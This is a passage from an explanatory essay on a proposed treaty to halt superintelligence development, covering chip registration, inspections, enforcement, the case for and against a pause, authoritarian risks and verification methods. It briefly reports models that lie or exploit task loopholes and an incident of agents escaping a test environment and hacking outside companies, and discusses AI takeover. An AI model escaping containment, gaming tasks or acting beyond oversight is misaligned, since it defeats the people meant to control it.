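The ban would start slightly below the amount of computation used to train some well-known 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them heavily. For a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show officials all its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could make exceptions for uses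 it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

To stop anyone from training a large model in secret, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a hidden cluster below the limit would be very slow. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

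Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore far below the size they are confident of detecting, and governments would have to find the smaller clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting and informants. New chips would be easier to track, because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

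Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. Companies could still run existing models, for example to answer users' questions. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to permitted work. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

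Limits on compute alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that would have needed 3⁵ × 10²⁴, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶, at the start. The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and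 think it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of the most important ones.

Each country would also use its own satellites and intelligence services, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If evidence pointed to a secret project, the Executive Council could call an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. A country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But since the council would need a consensus, either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on what its spies found.

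Enforcement would normally begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities, even in countries that never joined. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and would still face these measures if it tried to build superintelligence.

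The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions held:

- Alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.
- Governments had strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project was ready to develop AI with due caution.

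They expect that this could take decades. The conditions appear in their explanation of the treaty, not in its articles, and amending the articles requires consensus of the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the ban in place after the other thought it was safe to end.

### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, that secrets might leak through inspections, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. They accept that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk is greater on the present course. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to make a ban work without them.

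They also admit that the treaty might fail and that delay would weaken it. Delay has probably weakened it somewhat already. If algorithms have continued to improve threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves roughly what one of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025, so a model trained at the ban's compute limit would now be about as capable as DeepSeek-R1.

The draft also assumed that existing models were too weak to advance AI research much on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and that Anthropic warned AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty must control how people run existing models as well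 as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures. An effective ban would therefore have to be harsher the longer governments wait.

### The case for restriction

The case for accepting these costs starts with the fact that alignment is unsolved. An AI's goals come from automated training that adjusts hundreds of billions of internal numbers or more, not from code that engineers write. Nobody can fully explain from those numbers why a model made a choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least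 two outside companies. People could recover from that incident, but the argument for a halt is that harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

Companies that recognise this danger still have a reason to hurry. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing ahead even though all would be better off if everyone held back. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, who may build the dangerous system anyway. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor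 would probably catch up within a couple of years. This is a strong argument for rules that bind everyone, but it also means a national ban might achieve little.

A third reason is that extinction is irreversible. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, but the argument does not depend on an exact figure. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths, not counting people who might have lived later. Scher and colleagues add that governments already demand strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

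Governments could lift a halt that turned out to be unnecessary, but they could do nothing about a superintelligence that had already taken control. This is a reason for caution, though a weaker one if a halt might become permanent. During a halt, people would also continue to die of diseases that a successful superintelligence might have cured.

Time could also improve the odds. Alignment researchers could develop and test their methods without more capable systems constantly overtaking them. Governments could prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and extreme concentrations of power, which Scher and colleagues think would take years even if someone solved alignment quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models could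 hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the software at the leading AI companies.

One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough to solve it are more likely to be dangerous. They grant that the plan might work with much more caution than the industry now shows, but think it would be irresponsible to count on it. Bostrom doubts the value of time gained early, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system they are worried about.

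The last argument is that a halt would prevent suffering caused by superintelligence. Nobody would have built an AI powerful enough to create suffering workers, run simulations of sentient beings, or threaten to create suffering minds to get its way. In the previous section's invented figures, a 20% chance of a hostile takeover gave a 2% chance of vast suffering as a by-product. If a halt reduced the chance of a takeover to 10%, the chance of vast suffering by this route would fall to 1%.

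Researchers could also use a halt to investigate whether software can suffer. If they found that some designs could suffer, governments might ban those designs before profitable industries depended on them. People started to object to factory farming only after it had become a large business, which made it much harder to stop.

This argument should appeal even to someone who doesn't care whether humanity survives, since it concerns only what a superintelligence might do to other minds. It assumes that whoever builds superintelligence after the halt would be at least as careful as whoever would have built it without one. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let companies keep running existing models, so it would not protect those models if they can already suffer.

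### The political position in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate pause. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

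In September Amodei called for a slowdown. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators access, democratic governments to work with the industry to control the pace of development, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Axios reported in December that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

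David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a harmful product, rather than a system of official approval. Liability could discourage many ordinary harms, but it could not compensate anyone for extinction. Telling each company to slow down by itself also does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

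According to the December Axios report, Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting expensive tests that only large companies can afford. Some of Sacks's political opponents have a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

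How much a restriction protects leading companies from competition depends on the rule. The California bill exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so it would not burden small competitors. A strict ban would stop the leading companies from building their next models, but it could still protect their lead. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, for example, would let them go on selling access to models above the threshold while forbidding newcomers to train anything comparable, although it is not intended to favor them.

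The Trump administration has accepted some measures. Amodei says a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to his proposal for evaluators inside AI companies. He also says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the two governments as one of the early measures that could prepare the way for a treaty, though a hotline does not require either country to stop anything.

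Congress may want to go further. Parekh notes that the Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to seek heavy regulation, but points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Newsweek cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Someone can want guardrails without wanting a pause, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a ban. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that even Amodei's milder plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

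### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of advanced AI. He considers them "quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely each is. They fall into five groups.

| Source of harm | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | Governments build a strong apparatus of control, and the world becomes more totalitarian |
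| Delay | A recession increases conflict; people face other dangers for longer without help from advanced AI; a temporary pause becomes permanent |
| Evasion | Work moves to secret projects or less scrupulous countries; an exemption for national security moves it to the military; countries cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating; the campaign makes governments see AI as a strategic prize and compete harder |
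| Sudden resumption | Chips and algorithms continue to improve during the pause, and AI advances explosively when it ends |
| Politics | A pause comes too early; the rules are empty; warnings lose credibility; campaigning leads to extremism and polarisation; supporters of AI push back against safety work |

Some of the political harms could happen without any pause at all, since a failed campaign might be enough to cause them.

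If a pause comes too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. Scher and colleagues fear pausing too late. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and by the time the danger is obvious there may be more chips to track and secret facilities to find. Both worries are reasonable and hard to reconcile. A short, early pause looks like the worst choice, because it would use up public patience without giving researchers much time.

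Badly designed regulation could add paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the danger. For example, if a government banned training above a fixed compute threshold but let algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could soon build much more capable models without breaking the law. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by restricting research and allowing officials to lower the threshold, but those powers make their proposal more intrusive.

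If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore later warnings. One such call came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The leading companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, more than 1,100 of their employees were asking for ways to slow down, so the letter had not stopped people from making such requests. It may still have hurt the cause with some people. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

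**Polarisation and extremism.** Bostrom worries that some campaigners could become violent, though he gives no examples of such violence. He also worries that attitudes could harden until institutions could no longer pass careful, flexible rules. American opinion on AI does not yet divide neatly by party. Newsweek reports a new bipartisan caucus in Congress, and people on both the left and the right complain that AI companies want to write their own rules. This could change if a pause became one party's cause. Bostrom also thinks a moratorium would be more likely to last too long if it came from a mass movement against superintelligence than if officials adopted it for practical reasons.

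**Pushback from supporters of AI.** A campaign to restrict AI could lead AI companies to play down the risks and cut the funding and influence of safety researchers. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies instead publicly supported a slowdown, while much of the opposition came from Sacks and other critics of regulation. But a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown before any law requires one, so these companies could respond quite differently to a binding pause.

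Bostrom also mentions that a campaign for a pause could have benefits even if it fails. Governments and companies might spend more on safety research as an acceptable alternative to pausing, and the debate might lead the world to prepare more seriously for advanced AI.

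## How enforcing a ban could lead to lasting authoritarian rule

An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI could abuse its powers and might become impossible to remove. David Schneider-Joseph, who played a leading role in advising the US government on its AI chip export controls, argues this in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. He objects to the common framing of the choice as one between taking a very large risk from AI and slowing it down, accepting a delay that hardly matters on a cosmic scale. Whether those are the real alternatives depends on how governments would slow it down.

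Schneider-Joseph argues that AI chips have so many uses that nobody could control them strictly without intruding on everyone, and that whoever ran the controls would hold great power. He thinks this is especially dangerous while democracy is in decline, because politicians could use the controls to keep themselves in power permanently. He writes that the result "could plausibly be worse than no future at all". He thinks the risks of such measures are probably much greater than the risks they would prevent, though he gives no figures for either. He accepts some milder controls, such as certain export restrictions and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers.

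Even powerful regimes can end, as the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century did. A future tyranny might last longer if AI made surveillance much better, or if it were a worldwide authority with no outside rival to bring it down.

### Chips and uranium

Schneider-Joseph thinks it is wrong to compare strict controls on AI chips to existing controls on uranium, as supporters often do when they point out that nobody calls the uranium controls draconian. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, and inspectors can monitor it without knowing what households do with their electricity. An AI chip is a general-purpose machine. The same chip can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or help a hospital read scans, and an inspector has to look at the work itself to find out which it is doing. Schneider-Joseph spent months looking for a technical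 way to pick out only the dangerous uses and keep nearly everything else private, and concluded that there was probably none.

How much inspectors would have to see depends on what the ban forbids. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly limits the amount of computation used to train a model. Inspectors can learn a good deal about that from a data centre's power use and the speed of its internal connections, without reading anyone's conversations with a chatbot. Large clusters of AI chips, like nuclear reactors, are expensive, few in number, and not found in people's homes.

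The objection is much stronger against rules about how people use existing models. Suppose a government wants to stop AI systems from doing AI research. A request to make a piece of code run faster could come from a games company or from someone developing a better training method, and an inspector might have to read the whole exchange to tell which. The 2025 draft mostly avoided this problem by concentrating on training. Schneider-Joseph's objection has become more serious since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, because existing models can now help with AI research and an effective ban would probably need rules about their use.

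Monitoring would also have to extend to ordinary computers if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on them. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try, so they propose restricting research that would lead to such algorithms. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments would have to monitor those people to avoid monitoring everyone.

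### The power to decide who may compute

Schneider-Joseph argues that the people in charge would be powerful because the controls would have to be severe and what they controlled would be important. An official who can order a data centre to switch off can threaten any bank, newspaper or political party that depends on it. The agency that knew where every chip was would also be best placed to use some secretly for its own AI projects.

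But governments already control other essential things, including electricity grids, the money supply and the airwaves, and many have remained democratic. Under the draft treaty, each country would also keep its own police, army and courts. The most likely abuse would be domestic. A government might use the ban as a pretext for watching scientists it distrusted, or for closing the data centres of companies that supported its opponents. This could happen without a world government, wherever courts are weak and a ruler is willing to exploit them.

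An authority created for a narrow purpose could also gain broader powers. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of a global environmental agency. Since environmental rules affect nearly every industry, an agency with the power to enforce them would end up running much of its members' economic policy, and could eventually turn into a political union. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, an agency in charge of compute could follow the same path.

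Caplan also thinks totalitarianism becomes more likely whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could be used to justify a world government. The campaign for a ban rests on such a belief, but so did the Allied war effort in the Second World War, and Britain and the United States gave up most of their emergency controls afterward. The belief is a warning sign, but whether the risk of totalitarianism is worth taking depends largely on whether the danger is real. Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

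### Why past regimes ended

By totalitarian, Caplan means a regime that tries to transform how people think and behave, usually through terror and total control of the economy and the media. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He distinguishes them from merely authoritarian governments, which have been quite durable. He also thinks there was nothing inevitable about how soon the totalitarian ones ended:

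- **Nazi Germany** fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did.
- **The Soviet Union** moderated after Stalin died in 1953. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and Gorbachev's limited reforms later grew beyond his control.
- **China** changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping soon allowed most people to lead relatively normal lives under what was still a dictatorship.

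Caplan argues that the two communist systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth on the same scale, not because the systems did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders were unwilling partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, so they were also the most likely to lose faith in communism.

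A regime could try to avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. It would then have trouble borrowing ideas from abroad, fall behind its rivals and perhaps become weak enough for them to overthrow. Caplan admits the evidence is thin. The collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes were so interconnected that he counts them as a single case.

If Caplan is right, better surveillance of the public would not do much to prolong a tyranny, because the later Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to their rule came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Caplan therefore worried more about technologies that could remove such sceptics or make succession unnecessary, such as brain scans, genetic screening for conformity, and drugs that keep a dictator alive forever.

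AI could do some of this work, such as searching officials' messages for signs of doubt, which human censors would have been far too slow to do. More advanced systems might replace the officials, police and soldiers whose loyalty a ruler now needs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom mentions a centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. He adds that a ruler with such a force might have less reason for mass killing, since the regime would already be safe.

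A ban would leave today's models in use, and they may already be good enough to read every official's mail. But if the rulers obeyed their own ban, it would prevent anyone from building systems that could run a police state with hardly any human help. Caplan's account gives some reason for hope in that case, because a regime that still depended on people would still have to find loyal successors.

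### What Bostrom said about universal surveillance

Bostrom's paper is the best-known discussion of surveillance as a protection against catastrophe, and people often misread it as a recommendation. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

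- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation between countries.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

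To show why surveillance might matter, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every million might use one, so states would have to intercept every attempt. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which he calls a "freedom tag" to remind readers of Orwell. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

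Bostrom said that civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general ability to cope with inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale. He also said that in some cases the system would have to exist before the invention, because there might be only hours or days of warning. He called this a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons might outweigh.

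He did not say that governments should build the Panopticon, and he made no overall judgement about whether more surveillance would be good. He also left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He mostly set the drawbacks aside because they were already well known, but he did note that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also warned that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, that could be "game over for political progress".

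Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He also suggests that building such a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. This is possible, but whoever took power in the crisis could just as easily take over the careful system.

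Bostrom's case for watching everybody applies to weapons that one person could make. He puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, in which a few powerful competitors have an incentive to take risks that endanger everyone. He doubts that watching citizens would help with dangers of this kind, and thinks it might even worsen conflict between states. In his view, these dangers require a global authority that can make powerful countries cooperate. So his argument gives little support to using universal surveillance to enforce an AI ban, unless people could one day build superintelligence at home. It gives more support to the kind of worldwide authority that Caplan fears.

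### A world without rivals

Caplan's worst case is a totalitarian government that rules the whole world. Its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own. The regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that threatens the regime". Such a government would have its own reasons to keep a ban on a disruptive technology long after the original danger had passed.

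People living under it would also have no other country to move to, so they could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out. Today a government that treats people badly may lose some of its most skilled citizens to other countries, which gives it a reason to treat them better.

A few totalitarian states could be almost as stable as a single one. Caplan takes this possibility from Orwell's *1984*, in which three equally miserable empires are permanently at war and each uses its enemies to keep its people loyal. The draft treaty would give the leading role to the United States and China, which would remain rivals. Their rivalry would check tyranny only as long as one was noticeably freer than the other.

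Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. If we ignore the cases in between, these figures imply that he saw roughly a 20% chance of a world government, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% is about 5%.

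A treaty banning AI would not reduce the number of countries, so neither of Caplan's figures, 25% and 0.1%, quite fits a world with such a treaty. But if the treaty raised the probability of an eventual world government from 20% to 30%, his figures imply that the chance of lasting totalitarianism would rise from about 5% to about 7.6%. The 10-point increase is invented, and the other numbers are one economist's guesses. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, made a guess compatible with Caplan's. He thought the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two was "far less than 50%" even under a world government, but that the stakes were high enough to worry about anyway.

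Caplan did not seem alarmed by his own estimate. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. He wasn't worried about AI either, and said that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that worried him. He therefore advised against drastic action as someone who saw little danger in AI, and he did so long before today's AI systems existed.

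### From a bad regime to one worse than extinction

Schneider-Joseph's conclusion combines three outcomes with very different probabilities: a ban might produce a bad regime, the regime might become permanent, and it might cause so much suffering that extinction would have been better.

An authoritarian regime could imprison and kill large numbers of people, as many have, and for those alive at the time that may be reason enough to oppose a ban. Countries have usually recovered from such regimes, but the indirect effects could last longer. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, so their leaders miss approaching disasters. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. The same regimes are good at goals that need only force and resources, and Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly. A dictator who decided to break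 the AI ban might therefore build a powerful system fast and hear very little about its faults.

To be permanent, the regime would have to solve the problem of succession and either defeat its rivals or ensure that none offered a better life. It would then be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition if most of the value of humanity's future was lost. Even Caplan's 5% estimate is for a regime that lasts a thousand years, longer than almost any government in history, and not for a permanent one.

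People under a permanent regime might be quite content. Caplan points out that drugs or genetic engineering might make them so docile that their rulers wouldn't need terror, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. That would still be a terrible loss of freedom and human potential. Many people would say such a future isn't worse than extinction, though that depends on one's moral view. Caplan says only that permanent totalitarianism would "perhaps" be worse, and the passage he quotes in support is from *1984*, where the rulers want people to live in fear and pain.

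The risk of suffering on an astronomical scale comes mainly from vast numbers of digital minds, and a regime that enforced a ban on advanced AI would hold back the technology needed to create them. The regime could still torment billions of humans for a very long time, but to cause suffering on a much larger scale, it would probably have to abandon the ban and build the systems itself.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict ban had a 20% chance of producing an authoritarian regime over most of the world, that such a regime had a 20% chance of becoming permanent, and that a permanent one had a 10% chance of being worse than extinction. The chance of a permanent regime would be 4%, and the chance of a permanent regime worse than extinction would be 0.4%. Someone could be right that a ban would seriously endanger freedom, but if they treated the 20% chance of an authoritarian regime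 as the chance of a fate worse than extinction, they would overestimate the latter by a factor of fifty.

### Bans that did not need a police state

Jeffrey Heninger, in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, doubts that a ban would lead to tyranny. He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. The person might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. None of these happened. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were too expensive to build, which probably slowed economic growth.

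Heninger thinks critics of an AI pause make the same mistake. He quotes Nora Belrose, who fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and Matthew Barnett, who thinks an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is too weak. Heninger replies that ordinary institutions have held back other technologies. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Authorities in China arrested a researcher who had genetically modified human babies.

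Heninger argues that innovation depends on a few places with the right mixture of skills, money and law, so if regulation stops the work there, it often doesn't move elsewhere. AI development also depends on the few companies that can make the most advanced chips. If a pause lasted, investors and talented researchers would move to other fields, so he expects algorithms would improve much more slowly.

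These cases show that a ban doesn't always require a police state, but many involve technologies that are easier to restrict than AI. Countries that stopped building nuclear plants could get electricity from coal and gas, whereas a company or army that gave up advanced AI might have no good substitute. Biological weapons are perhaps a closer comparison, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them but secretly continued its weapons program. The world avoided intrusive inspections in that case by letting the ban fail. Heninger also says it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop people copying it. Developers have already trained many models above the draft treaty's limit, so a ban would now have to do some of both.

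Most of Heninger's examples cover about fifty years, and he thinks they are useful evidence about a pause of a century but much weaker evidence about one of a thousand years. But he doubts that a police state would do any better over that long. Any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and if even the elite stop believing in a police state, it will not last. Caplan would agree about the elite, but he would add that they are easier to keep loyal when they have never seen anything better.

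### The danger of tyranny without a ban

A ban might still be the safer choice if uncontrolled AI would help dictators even more. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, such as centralised computing and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They could gain an economic and military advantage that nobody could challenge. A halt would give societies time to decide who should have such power and how to restrain them.

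AI can help would-be autocrats long before that. Scher and colleagues mention its use for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and some have fallen because the army refused to fire on a crowd. Without a ban, machines may eventually do the work of those soldiers and officials.

The comparison is less clear than Scher and colleagues suggest. They argue for a halt on the grounds that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey anyone. If they are right, the company's owners would not become dictators, because they could not control the system either. Permanent rule by a handful of people is a danger mainly if alignment turns out to be easier than Scher and colleagues expect. So someone who is very pessimistic about alignment should support a halt mostly to prevent extinction, while someone more optimistic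 has a stronger reason to fear tyranny, with or without a ban.

The risk also depends on whether one group could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In a footnote about AI and other breakthroughs, Caplan called it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to subjugate the world. The leading AI companies are only months apart, which supports his view. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could be enough.

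Scher and colleagues do not estimate either risk. To reassure readers, they point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These are precedents for a democracy holding such powers, but they are less reassuring to someone who, like Schneider-Joseph, thinks the US is becoming less democratic.

### Which safeguards exist

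The simplest safeguard is to inspect only large facilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how rival states could check uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and leave smaller projects alone. Limiting inspections by size needs no new technology. The draft treaty would go much further and require registration of any cluster of more than 16 leading chips. That would include universities and small companies, but hardly any households. Whether governments could keep to either limit depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs.

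Baker and colleagues find that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance, some of which could protect trade secrets and private data.

| Method | How it works | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but states might not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Mostly a design; the strongest versions need new hardware |
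| Sensors | Power meters and other instruments help inspectors check that declared jobs account for all the computing | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but the results depend on how loyal the staff are to those breaking the rules |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Ready, but skilled liars may escape, and better lie detectors would be open to abuse |
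| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | In use already, but hard for other countries to check |

The methods that were ready all involve watching or questioning people. Those that might protect privacy best were the least developed, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around them until much more research is done. If governments imposed a worldwide ban soon, they would have to rely heavily on informants and spies, as police states traditionally have.

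Researchers have worked on better methods for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for how one country could check another's training runs. In principle a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shavit thought this would take far too much computation for a large model. He suggested instead running the checks on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust. In one type of check, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. The verifier then repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the results match.

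Some newer methods check AI services in a similar way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one that works on standard equipment. A customer can repeat selected parts of a company's computation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps the data secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test of whether a particular model produced an answer. The company first commits to a fixed set of internal numbers for the model. The verifier then follows a random path backwards through the network and checks the arithmetic at each step.

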